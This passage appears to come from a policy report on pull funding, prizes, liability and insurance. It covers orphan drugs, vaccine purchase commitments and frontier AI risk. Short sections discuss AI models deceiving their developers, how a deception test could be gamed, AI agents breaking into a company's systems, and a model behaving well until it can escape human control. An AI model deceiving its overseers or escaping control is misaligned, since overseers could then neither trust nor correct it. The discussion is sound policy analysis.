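The FDA approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act and 274 from 2006 to 2015, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019). The number before the act is uncertain, though. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified as orphan drugs, or about 3.5 a year. It also lists 88 approvals in the act's first ten years. That is nearly nine times the first count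 for the previous decade, but only two and a half times the yearly rate in the second estimate. Biotechnology, faster FDA reviews and grants to small companies also contributed to the growth, and some early approvals were of drugs that companies had promised to submit before the act passed.

The economist Wesley Yin separated the law's effect from these trends by comparing rare diseases with others that had slightly too many patients to qualify. His draft paper *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (2006) estimated that the law increased the yearly number of new trials for long-recognized rare diseases by 68 percent. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) reports that the increase lasted only for the more common of these diseases. For the rarest, there was a burst of trials soon after the law passed, probably of drugs that companies had already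 discovered and shelved.

We would expect this from a tax credit, which lowers a company's costs without adding to its sales. If trials cost 100, a credit for half of that makes a drug that will earn 70 worth developing, but not one that will earn 20. A purchase commitment of 100 would help with both. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) reports that about 5 percent of rare diseases had an approved drug by 2022. Seven of the ten diseases that attracted the most drug candidates were cancers.

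### Splitting diseases and raising prices

A company can also qualify by dividing a common disease into parts, each with fewer than 200,000 patients. This may make medical sense, since a drug that fails in most patients with a disease may work very well in those with a particular mutation. But it may also be a way to collect the tax credit on a drug that doctors will prescribe to everyone with the disease.

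Yin's draft found signs of the second motive. Companies ran many more trials on subdivisions of diseases with slightly over 200,000 patients, but seldom subdivided diseases that already qualified. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the small approved patient groups could explain. The draft classed about a quarter of the trials that the act generated as artificial splitting. The published version, *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin 2009), was milder. It found that half of the total research response went to subdivided diseases, but that only a tenth of that research would have happened without the law, which implies that pure waste was about 5 percent of the response.

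That share may be much higher now, because prices have risen so much that more rare-disease drugs would pay for themselves. Bagley and colleagues calculated from a large database of insurance claims that average yearly spending per patient on brand-name orphan drugs rose from about $1,100 in 1995–2005 to $3,600 in 2006–2016. For other brand-name drugs, it rose from about $200 to $380. Orphan drugs' share of all brand-name spending rose from 7.3 to 20.6 percent.

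The seven-year exclusivity can explain only part of these prices. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that it extended the average orphan drug's protection from competition by 0.8 years, because patents usually last longer. Generic manufacturers often stay away even after all protection ends, since a market of a few thousand patients is too small to share. The law encouraged companies to develop these drugs but did not limit what they could charge.

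### Vouchers for faster review

Congress later created a reward that needs no budget. When the FDA approves a drug for certain neglected diseases or rare childhood diseases, it gives the company a priority review voucher. The holder can use it to have any other drug reviewed in six months instead of ten, or sell it to another company. The voucher does not lower the standard for approval.

In October 2026 Ultragenyx agreed to sell a voucher for $203 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash* (2026). Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $190 million, and RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* reports another sale at a similar price. Four extra months on the market are worth $203 million only if the buyer's drug will earn more than about $600 million a year in profit. Vouchers are therefore worth most to makers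 of very profitable drugs, who in effect pay for research on unprofitable ones.

Ultragenyx earned its voucher with a treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood disease, and set a list price of $3.95 million (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*). At that price, the voucher brings in as much as treating 51 children. For such a rare disease, that much revenue could easily determine whether a drug is worth developing.

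There is little evidence that vouchers have changed such decisions. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found only a few studies, which reported little or no effect on drug development, although companies told the auditors that vouchers were one factor they considered. *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in companies working on rare diseases has increased since Congress renewed the program, but investors may also be responding to the FDA's looser evidence requirements for these diseases. A company starting research today can't know what a voucher will sell for in ten years. One sold for $350 million in 2015, and within a few years the price was closer to $100 million.

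The faster review also burdens FDA staff, who have to hurry through a drug that may offer patients nothing new and have less time for other drugs.

In 2025 Makary's FDA created a second kind of voucher, promising decisions within one or two months on drugs that officials judged to serve national priorities, such as lower prices or American manufacturing. Companies could not sell these vouchers. The agency put the program on hold in November 2026, six months after Makary left (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*). Experts had repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the recipients. A reward can steer research only if companies know years in advance how to earn it. Choosing among nearly finished drugs may speed those drugs up, but it gives companies little reason to start new ones.

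### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In the early 2000s, pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for those countries and did not cover some of the strains common there.

A company thinking of supplying such a vaccine faces what economists call a hold-up problem. Once it has built a factory, the company will accept any price above the cost of running it, even one that doesn't cover the cost of building it. A large public buyer can take advantage of this by offering a low price. A company that foresees this will build a small factory or none.

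An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or is not yet supplied, or to top up its price, if it meets a specification. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for one. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews how it worked. All three economists helped design it.

The program began in 2009 under Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries. A manufacturer had to promise to supply a fixed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, which Gavi and the receiving countries paid. In return, the manufacturer got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the annual target of 200 million doses. The fund paid this out as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, bringing the price to $7.

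| | One firm supplying 50 million doses a year | All firms together, at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Doses over ten years | 500 million | 2 billion |
| Money from the fund | $375 million | $1.5 billion |
| Doses sold at $7.00 | 107 million | 429 million |
| Doses sold at $3.50 or less | 393 million | 1,571 million |
| Highest average price per dose | $4.25 | $4.25 |

The top-up therefore covered only about 21 percent of the doses. It let manufacturers recover the cost of their factories early, and the cap kept the vaccine affordable afterward. For comparison, the US government was paying $137 a dose in 2019.

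Tying the money to promised capacity was important because it gave firms a reason to promise more. If the fund had paid an extra $3.50 on every dose until the money ran out, a single manufacturer with a small factory could eventually have collected all of it, and a larger factory would only have brought the money sooner. Under the actual rule, a firm that promised 10 million doses a year could receive only $75 million in total.

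### Invention or supply

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased that amount. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

The vaccine saved those lives, but some of the children would have received it without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

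A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence. Before the commitment took effect, campaigners had already persuaded many governments that pneumococcus was a serious threat, and the World Health Organization had recommended the vaccine. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent about $1.2 billion on the vaccine, beyond the $851 million from the fund. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They argue that the vaccine was such good value, at $83 per year of healthy life, that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the commitment.

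The evidence that the commitment sped up invention is much weaker. The first two vaccines were already in late-stage development when donors chose the disease. They came out about when their makers had expected before the commitment, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015). The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, did not qualify until 2019, and the institute had also received push funding from the Gates Foundation. When the institute joined the program, Gavi (2020) declared that the commitment "has now achieved everything it set out to do". Gavi's final evaluation later found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines, although it did encourage manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs.

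The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the money was largely a subsidy for two big companies. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund and the Serum Institute 5 percent. The Serum Institute charged $2 a dose. If every manufacturer had accepted that price, the program would have saved $1.50 a dose, or $3 billion over its target of 2 billion doses, twice the size of the fund.

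Kremer and colleagues reply that the designers did not know the lowest price manufacturers would accept, and that guessing too low could have left children without a vaccine. By their estimate, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. That is a good argument for starting with a generous price. But both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have taken less from the beginning.

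To attract a third manufacturer, Gavi held back part of the fund for later entrants, so GSK and Pfizer expanded production less than they might have. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

Donors may have picked an almost finished product for political reasons. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with a product close to market have the most to gain from lobbying, and that politicians prefer results while they are still in office. There is still no clear evidence that a purchase commitment can bring about an invention that is far from completion. Governments promised to buy Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the vaccines arrived within a year, but demand was already enormous, the vaccines built on decades of publicly funded research, and the United States also shielded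 the manufacturers from most lawsuits.

### Proposals for AI

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo on interpretability, the study of AI models' inner workings. The memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, proposes that Congress pay for this research through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments. It also recommends that government laboratories work with AI companies on testing, and that federal agencies favor interpretable models when they buy AI.

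A preference for interpretable models in government purchasing could influence developers that would ignore a grant. But officials would need some way to rank models by how well people understand them, because otherwise every company would describe its model as interpretable. Even according to the memo, it may be too early for standard measures.

The same difficulty makes push funding the better choice for most interpretability research today. The Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* finds that purchase commitments work best once the basic research is done and engineers know the remaining steps. Interpretability hasn't reached that stage, and the FAS memo cites company projections that understanding models' internals reliably could take five to ten years.

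Proposals from 2026 put more emphasis on pull funding. They include a prize of more than $100 million for a hard safety goal, a commitment to top up the price paid for auditing tools, and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller tasks such as reproducing a published result. CGD estimates that the AI boom could produce $37 billion to $100 billion a year in charitable spending, and it proposes a permanent institution to hold such money, verify results and pay winners. Independence from donors would be especially important for AI safety, because people who made their fortunes at AI companies should not decide whether a test that finds fault with those companies' models deserves a prize.

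CGD's list of projects, which would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, includes $3.5 billion for antiviral drugs that work against many kinds of virus, but no AI safety product. These drugs are a good example of the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, because they would help against an engineered virus. They are also much easier to specify than a safe model, because researchers can measure whether a drug stops a virus.

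### What a test for deception would have to do

A prize goes to whoever meets its stated criteria, whether or not the winning entry is practical to use. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. A team reached that target within three years, as measured on ratings Netflix had kept secret. Netflix never used the full winning system because it decided the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

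Suppose a donor offers $500 million for "a reliable test for deception" in AI models. The contract first has to define deception. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be mistaken, and one that says only true things can still mislead by leaving something out. The donor might define deception narrowly, as asserting something the model internally represents as false.

The donor then needs examples in which it is known whether the model lied. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's internals whether it believes what it says, so researchers would probably train some models to lie about simple facts and mix their lies with honest answers. A company would win if its test caught 95 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of the honest answers. A test could meet that standard in several ways without being what the donor wanted.

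| What the contract requires | How a company could meet it without the purpose | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of the lies in a published set | Tune the test to those examples | Keep the examples secret |
| Catch 95% of the lies in a secret set | Detect traces of the training that taught the models to lie | Have rival teams create lying models by different methods, and pay them for each lie the test misses |
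| Flag at most 1% of honest answers | Pass, although most alarms in real use would be false | Set the limit using a realistic mix of lies and honest answers |
| Work on current models | Deliver a test that next year's models evade | Spread the payment over several years, and continue it only if the test works on new models |

A 1 percent rate of false alarms could make the test useless in practice when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The test would catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the test could flag no more than about one honest answer in 10,000.

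Even with every repair, the examples would contain only lies that people had arranged. A model that learned on its own to deceive its developers might do it differently. Nobody can count the deceptions that a test misses, whereas a vaccine buyer can name the strains a vaccine must cover and later count the children who fall ill. The contract would buy a test for the kinds of lies that researchers know how to produce. Such a test could still be quite useful, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of honesty.

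Kremer and colleagues suggest making users pay part of the price as a further safeguard when a product is hard to specify. A health ministry will not spend its own money on a vaccine that meets the specification but does not suit its patients. For AI tests, this safeguard would work badly if developers were the users, because a developer may prefer a test that its own models pass. Outside evaluators and government agencies would be better customers, since they have more reason to want a test that finds problems.

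Developers would also lobby over the wording of the specification. A developer that had nearly finished its own test would want the specification to fit it, much as the pneumococcal fund suited companies whose vaccines were almost ready.

### Whether developers would notice the money

A reward only has to be large compared with the cost of earning it, not with the company's income. The whole pneumococcal fund, spread over ten years, would come to $150 million a year, slightly more than the roughly $137 million that a company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in each day. Pfizer had sales of more than $60 billion in 2010 and still took part in the program.

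Pfizer's vaccine was already finished, however. For a frontier developer, the main cost of a new safety project may be the researchers and chips it takes away from the next model. If the project delayed that model by a month and cost the company 2 percent of a year's sales, the loss would be $1 billion, twice the reward for the deception test. The largest developers would therefore mostly claim rewards for work they had already done or planned to do. The donor would be paying for work that would have happened anyway, as critics of the Orphan Drug Act suspect is the case with many rare-disease drugs.

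Smaller organizations have more reason to respond. METR's $71 million in new commitments was a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator, and the deception reward would be seven times that. But start-ups and universities would need money before they won anything, and access to models that only the developers have. A sensible program would combine grants for early work with a reward for results, and get developers to promise access before the contest began.

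A large developer might value a voucher for faster government review more than cash. If a company received a shorter review of a future model in return for a proven safety method, the time saved could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Drug vouchers are tolerable because the FDA applies the same standard of evidence whether the review is fast or slow. But the current 30-day review of AI models already leaves testers little time, so a shorter one would probably be less thorough. If the voucher could be sold, the least careful developer might also be the one to buy it.

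### When safety research also speeds capability

Some safety research makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of work on making AI do what people want. It then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. The FAS memo argues that interpretability would likewise let agencies use AI in high-stakes work and help researchers correct outdated facts in a model.

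The argument for a subsidy is weaker when a safety method increases sales, because developers already have a reason to pay for it. They have much less reason to pay for research that might show a model is too dangerous to release, so public money would probably add more there.

It also means a subsidy could make more dangerous models arrive sooner. In Gan's model, faster racing already cancels part of the benefit of extra safety work, and a safety method that also made models more capable would cancel more of it.

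Funders can reduce this risk by choosing targets that do little to make a model more capable, such as protection against theft, monitoring of AI agents and independent testing. They can also borrow the vaccine program's price cap and require winners to license their methods cheaply to every developer. Otherwise a winning developer could keep the safest method to itself to beat its rivals, whose models would remain as dangerous as before.

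## Liability and insurance

A prize works only if the donor can describe the desired result in advance, but liability law doesn't require this. It makes a company compensate the people it harms and leaves the company to find the cheapest way to avoid harming them. This is why the firm in the worked example ran its test once it was liable for the whole harm.

Courts apply two main rules. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

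B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2 percent chance each year of a leak that would do $20 million of damage, and a valve costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The valve prevents $200,000 of expected damage a year, so an owner who doesn't install it is negligent. With the valve, the plant still causes $200,000 of expected damage a year, which the neighbors bear under a negligence rule. Strict liability makes the owner pay for that damage, which gives the owner a reason to look for a better valve, or to close the plant if it earns less than the damage it does.

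According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), courts applying negligence in practice mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If no other plant has a safety valve, a court may find it reasonable to leave one out. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because the few companies a court would judge also set the industry's practice.

### Where liability fails to deter

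Liability deters less when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, as in the worked example. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces the effect. The insurer has more money at stake than the company does, so it charges careless companies more.

Liability also fails when nobody can trace the cause. Suppose 1,000 people in a city lose money to telephone fraud each year, and a new voice-cloning tool raises the number to 1,200. The tool caused 200 of the losses, but each victim can show only a one-in-six chance that it caused theirs. Courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,200 would lose their cases. If the tool had raised the number to 3,000, all 3,000 might win, including 1,000 whose losses it didn't cause.

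Asbestos is an example of liability for harm that appears decades later. Workers who breathed the fibers in the 1950s and 1960s often fell ill 20 to 50 years afterward. Lawsuits multiplied after a federal appeals court held in 1973 that manufacturers should have warned insulation workers of the danger. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust it created for victims later cut its payments to about 5 percent of each claim's agreed value. The RAND Corporation estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002. Companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion, and 42 percent of that reached the claimants.

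The threat of such liability did little to protect workers in the 1950s. A manager who discounts the future at 10 percent a year treats a $100 million loss 30 years away as a $5.7 million loss today, and will probably have retired by then.

Insurers could not correct this either. They normally reward care with a lower premium the next year, but that works only if claims arrive quickly. Asbestos policies typically covered any injury that occurred while they were in force, no matter when the victim sued, so insurers were still paying claims decades after collecting the premiums. Trout adds that an underwriter who sells such policies too cheaply can take credit for the sales and leave the losses to a successor.

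### How liability affects innovation

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that low or moderate liability costs encouraged manufacturers to innovate, while very high costs discouraged them. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability raised R&D intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as expected if companies were redesigning products for safety. But the study compared different companies, and a company with risky new products might have both a large research budget and a large insurance bill.

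A later study, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), examines a case with a clearer cause. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its implants began to break apart in patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. Galasso and Luo count 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, compared with total revenue from the implants of a few thousand dollars.

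DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers, and in an industry survey about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. The shortage affected products that had nothing to do with the lawsuits, such as heart valves and pacemakers.

Galasso and Luo found that after 1990, patenting on medical implants other than jaw and breast implants fell by 36 percent relative to patenting on other medical devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. A loss of confidence in implants among surgeons and patients is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because it would have hurt foreign manufacturers too.

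In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from devices that were never developed at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the harm from any injuries those devices would have caused.

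Liability did so much damage here because it fell on a company that earned almost nothing from implants and played no part in designing them. It seems to do less damage when it falls on the companies that design the product. In a separate study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that medical device companies introduced fewer new products in categories where plaintiffs had sued. But their patenting did not slow, and the litigation appeared to push them toward safer devices.

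Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw in the same way, since large companies supply many start-ups that could go bankrupt. A developer that earns $2,000 a year from a start-up's medical chatbot may stop supplying it if each wrong diagnosis could get the developer sued. But DuPont could not have made a jaw implant safer, whereas an AI developer can retrain its model or monitor how customers use it, so an exemption as broad as the 1998 law's would be much harder to justify for AI developers.

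### Nuclear power's capped liability

Congress has twice replaced ordinary liability with a bargain. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much a nuclear plant's owner would have to pay after an accident, and in exchange ensured that money would be available for victims. The industry still considers the limit necessary for building any new American reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

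| Source of money for one accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance that the owner buys for each site | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Possible surcharge of 5 percent on those payments | About $0.75 billion |
| Limit on the industry's liability | About $16.3 billion |

Owners make the pooled payments only after an accident and pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full sum would take about seven years. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the limit. The plant owner takes on all liability to the public, so suppliers avoid the problem DuPont faced. The owner also gives up most legal defenses after a severe release.

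The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost far less than the limit. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion.

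Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners get free protection against the largest losses. The value of that protection depends on the probability of a very large accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of damage, of which owners would pay $16.3 billion. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the protection would be worth about $840,000 a year, somewhat less than the $1.1 million average premium for a site with one reactor. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be worth about $8.4 million a year.

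Supporters reply that the pool gives victims a secure source of compensation, which is a good argument because few electric companies could pay $16 billion alone. The argument is weaker on safety, since careful and careless owners pay the same amount into the pool.

The protection is also thinnest for some of the newest designs. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the pool. One policy of no more than $74 million could cover a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to a limit of $560 million. A compute threshold for AI insurance could leave a similar gap if small models became dangerous.

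### No-fault compensation for vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

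Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now file claims against the government in a federal court, where officials called special masters decide them. PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* explains that an official table lists recognized injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. A family whose case fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, but other families do.

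A tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the scheme, and the rate is higher for vaccines that protect against several diseases. PolicyRisk puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion and total payments since 1988 at more than $5 billion. The scheme covers medical costs, lost earnings and lawyers' fees. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. Congress has not raised those limits since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled.

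The tax does not depend on how safe a vaccine is. The Supreme Court also held in *Bruesewitz* that families cannot sue by arguing that a better design would have prevented the injury. The scheme therefore relies on the FDA to keep vaccines safe. Giving AI developers similar protection now would remove one incentive for safety, and AI has no comparable regulator to make up for the loss.

The bargain may have encouraged research. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policies meant to increase the use of existing ones. The policies were the 1986 act, a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare coverage of flu shots. Because the last two raised demand, the result is good evidence that companies respond to expected profits but weaker evidence about liability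 in particular.

Victims can also get little compensation when Congress protects manufacturers from lawsuits. People who say a Covid-19 vaccine injured them have to use a separate, less generous scheme for emergency medical products. By June 2026 it had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004 of them, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Officials had found 149 claims eligible and paid 90. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak or lacked medical records, but people are unlikely to believe they gave up their right to sue for something worthwhile when the scheme pays so rarely.

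### Who pays for AI's mistakes now

Early cases suggest that a business using an AI system often pays for the system's errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given false advice about refunds. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model are in the same position as Air Canada.

Developers now face more direct claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, which made strict liability possible. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. The parents of a 16-year-old brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors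 whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A revised Product Liability Directive will soon make European law clearer. For products sold from December 9, 2026, EU countries must treat software, including AI, as a product and hold its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove what went wrong, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Victims of slow-developing injuries have up to 25 years to sue. These rules address two of the weaknesses of ordinary liability, but only individuals can claim under them. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the company would have to rely on other law.

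In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to make AI systems subject to federal product liability. More recently, the Senate's draft AI bill proposed a duty of care. By contrast, a California bill, SB 813, originally offered developers a defense against injury lawsuits if a private body had certified them. Unlike the vaccine scheme, it did not pair this protection with a fund for victims.

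Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI claims. Few older policies mention AI, and courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, so Trout thinks existing policies cover most of the small accidents seen so far. That gives insurers a reason to write exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. Start-ups and some established insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate coverage for AI errors.

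Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and these include several of the disasters people fear most from AI.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance can also make a company more careful if the insurer inspects it, refuses to cover it unless it takes certain precautions, or pays for safety research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks which effect is likely to be stronger.

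| | Insurer is more likely to reduce harm | Insurer is more likely just to price it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | A few very large ones | Many small ones |
| Losses | Rare and potentially ruinous | Small and frequent |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual that its customers own | A general insurer |
| Competition | One insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Rivals can copy that work and undercut it |
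| Liability rule | Strict, so accidents cost money regardless of the paperwork | Negligence, which leaves more room for legal maneuvers |

An insurer with many small policies can charge a cautious price, wait for claims and adjust. It can't wait if a single claim might bankrupt it. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent releases sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm.

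An insurer can cut its costs without preventing any accidents. Some cyber insurers have steered customers to lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures confidential. Under negligence law, a single insurer for a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because courts will judge its customers against those standards.

Pooling has the most to offer in research. Suppose a new method of monitoring AI agents would cost 60 to develop and would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by 20. No developer would pay for it alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. A mutual owned by all five would save 100, so it should pay the 60. American car insurers similarly funded a joint institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout accepts that an AI insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers'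 current products.

### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout proposes a law requiring each of the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude those risks, and developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

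Trout expects few insurers to voluntarily offer more than about $500 million of coverage. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers don't.

Nuclear power is again the model. After Three Mile Island, plant owners realized that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only the institute's members and uses its inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

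The nuclear history also gives reasons for caution. An ordinary insurer that specialized in nuclear power already covered Three Mile Island, and plant owners had shared liability for one another's accidents since 1975, but the owners did not police each other properly until after the accident. When they did, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed them and could revoke a careless owner's license. Most American electric companies at the time were also local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report partly to keep it from rivals. A mutual insurer would have to see such evidence without passing it to the developers that own the insurer.

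The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of a particular AI company, because insurers have struggled to price individual companies' risk even for cyberattacks. Trout replies that an insurer can still require basic precautions and charge according to the size of a company's operations. Charging by size would discourage reckless expansion, but it would not reward the safer of two equally large developers.

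The size of the possible harm is a harder limit. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability insurance. Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, and Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts their choices more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but it doesn't follow for a disaster costing trillions, since all American property and liability insurers together had only about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses.

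### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

A company has no reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it or nobody would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

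Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose also that the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a lesser accident that leads to a lawsuit. To make the developer take the $1 billion into account, the court would have to award

$1 billion ÷ 10% = $10 billion

in punitive damages after the lesser accident. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion on average, before any disaster.

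The calculation depends on two probabilities that no court knows. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right award would be $100 million. Experts can disagree about AI risks by more than that, so the outcome might depend on which expert the jury believed.

Current American law would also make punitive damages on this scale hard to win. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the lesser accident did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. An award that large could also bankrupt many developers, so Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance.

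The proposal works only for catastrophes that are preceded by smaller accidents. A model that behaved well until it could escape human control might never produce a suitable case for the courts. Developers would also have more reason to prevent failures that lead to lawsuits than those that don't.

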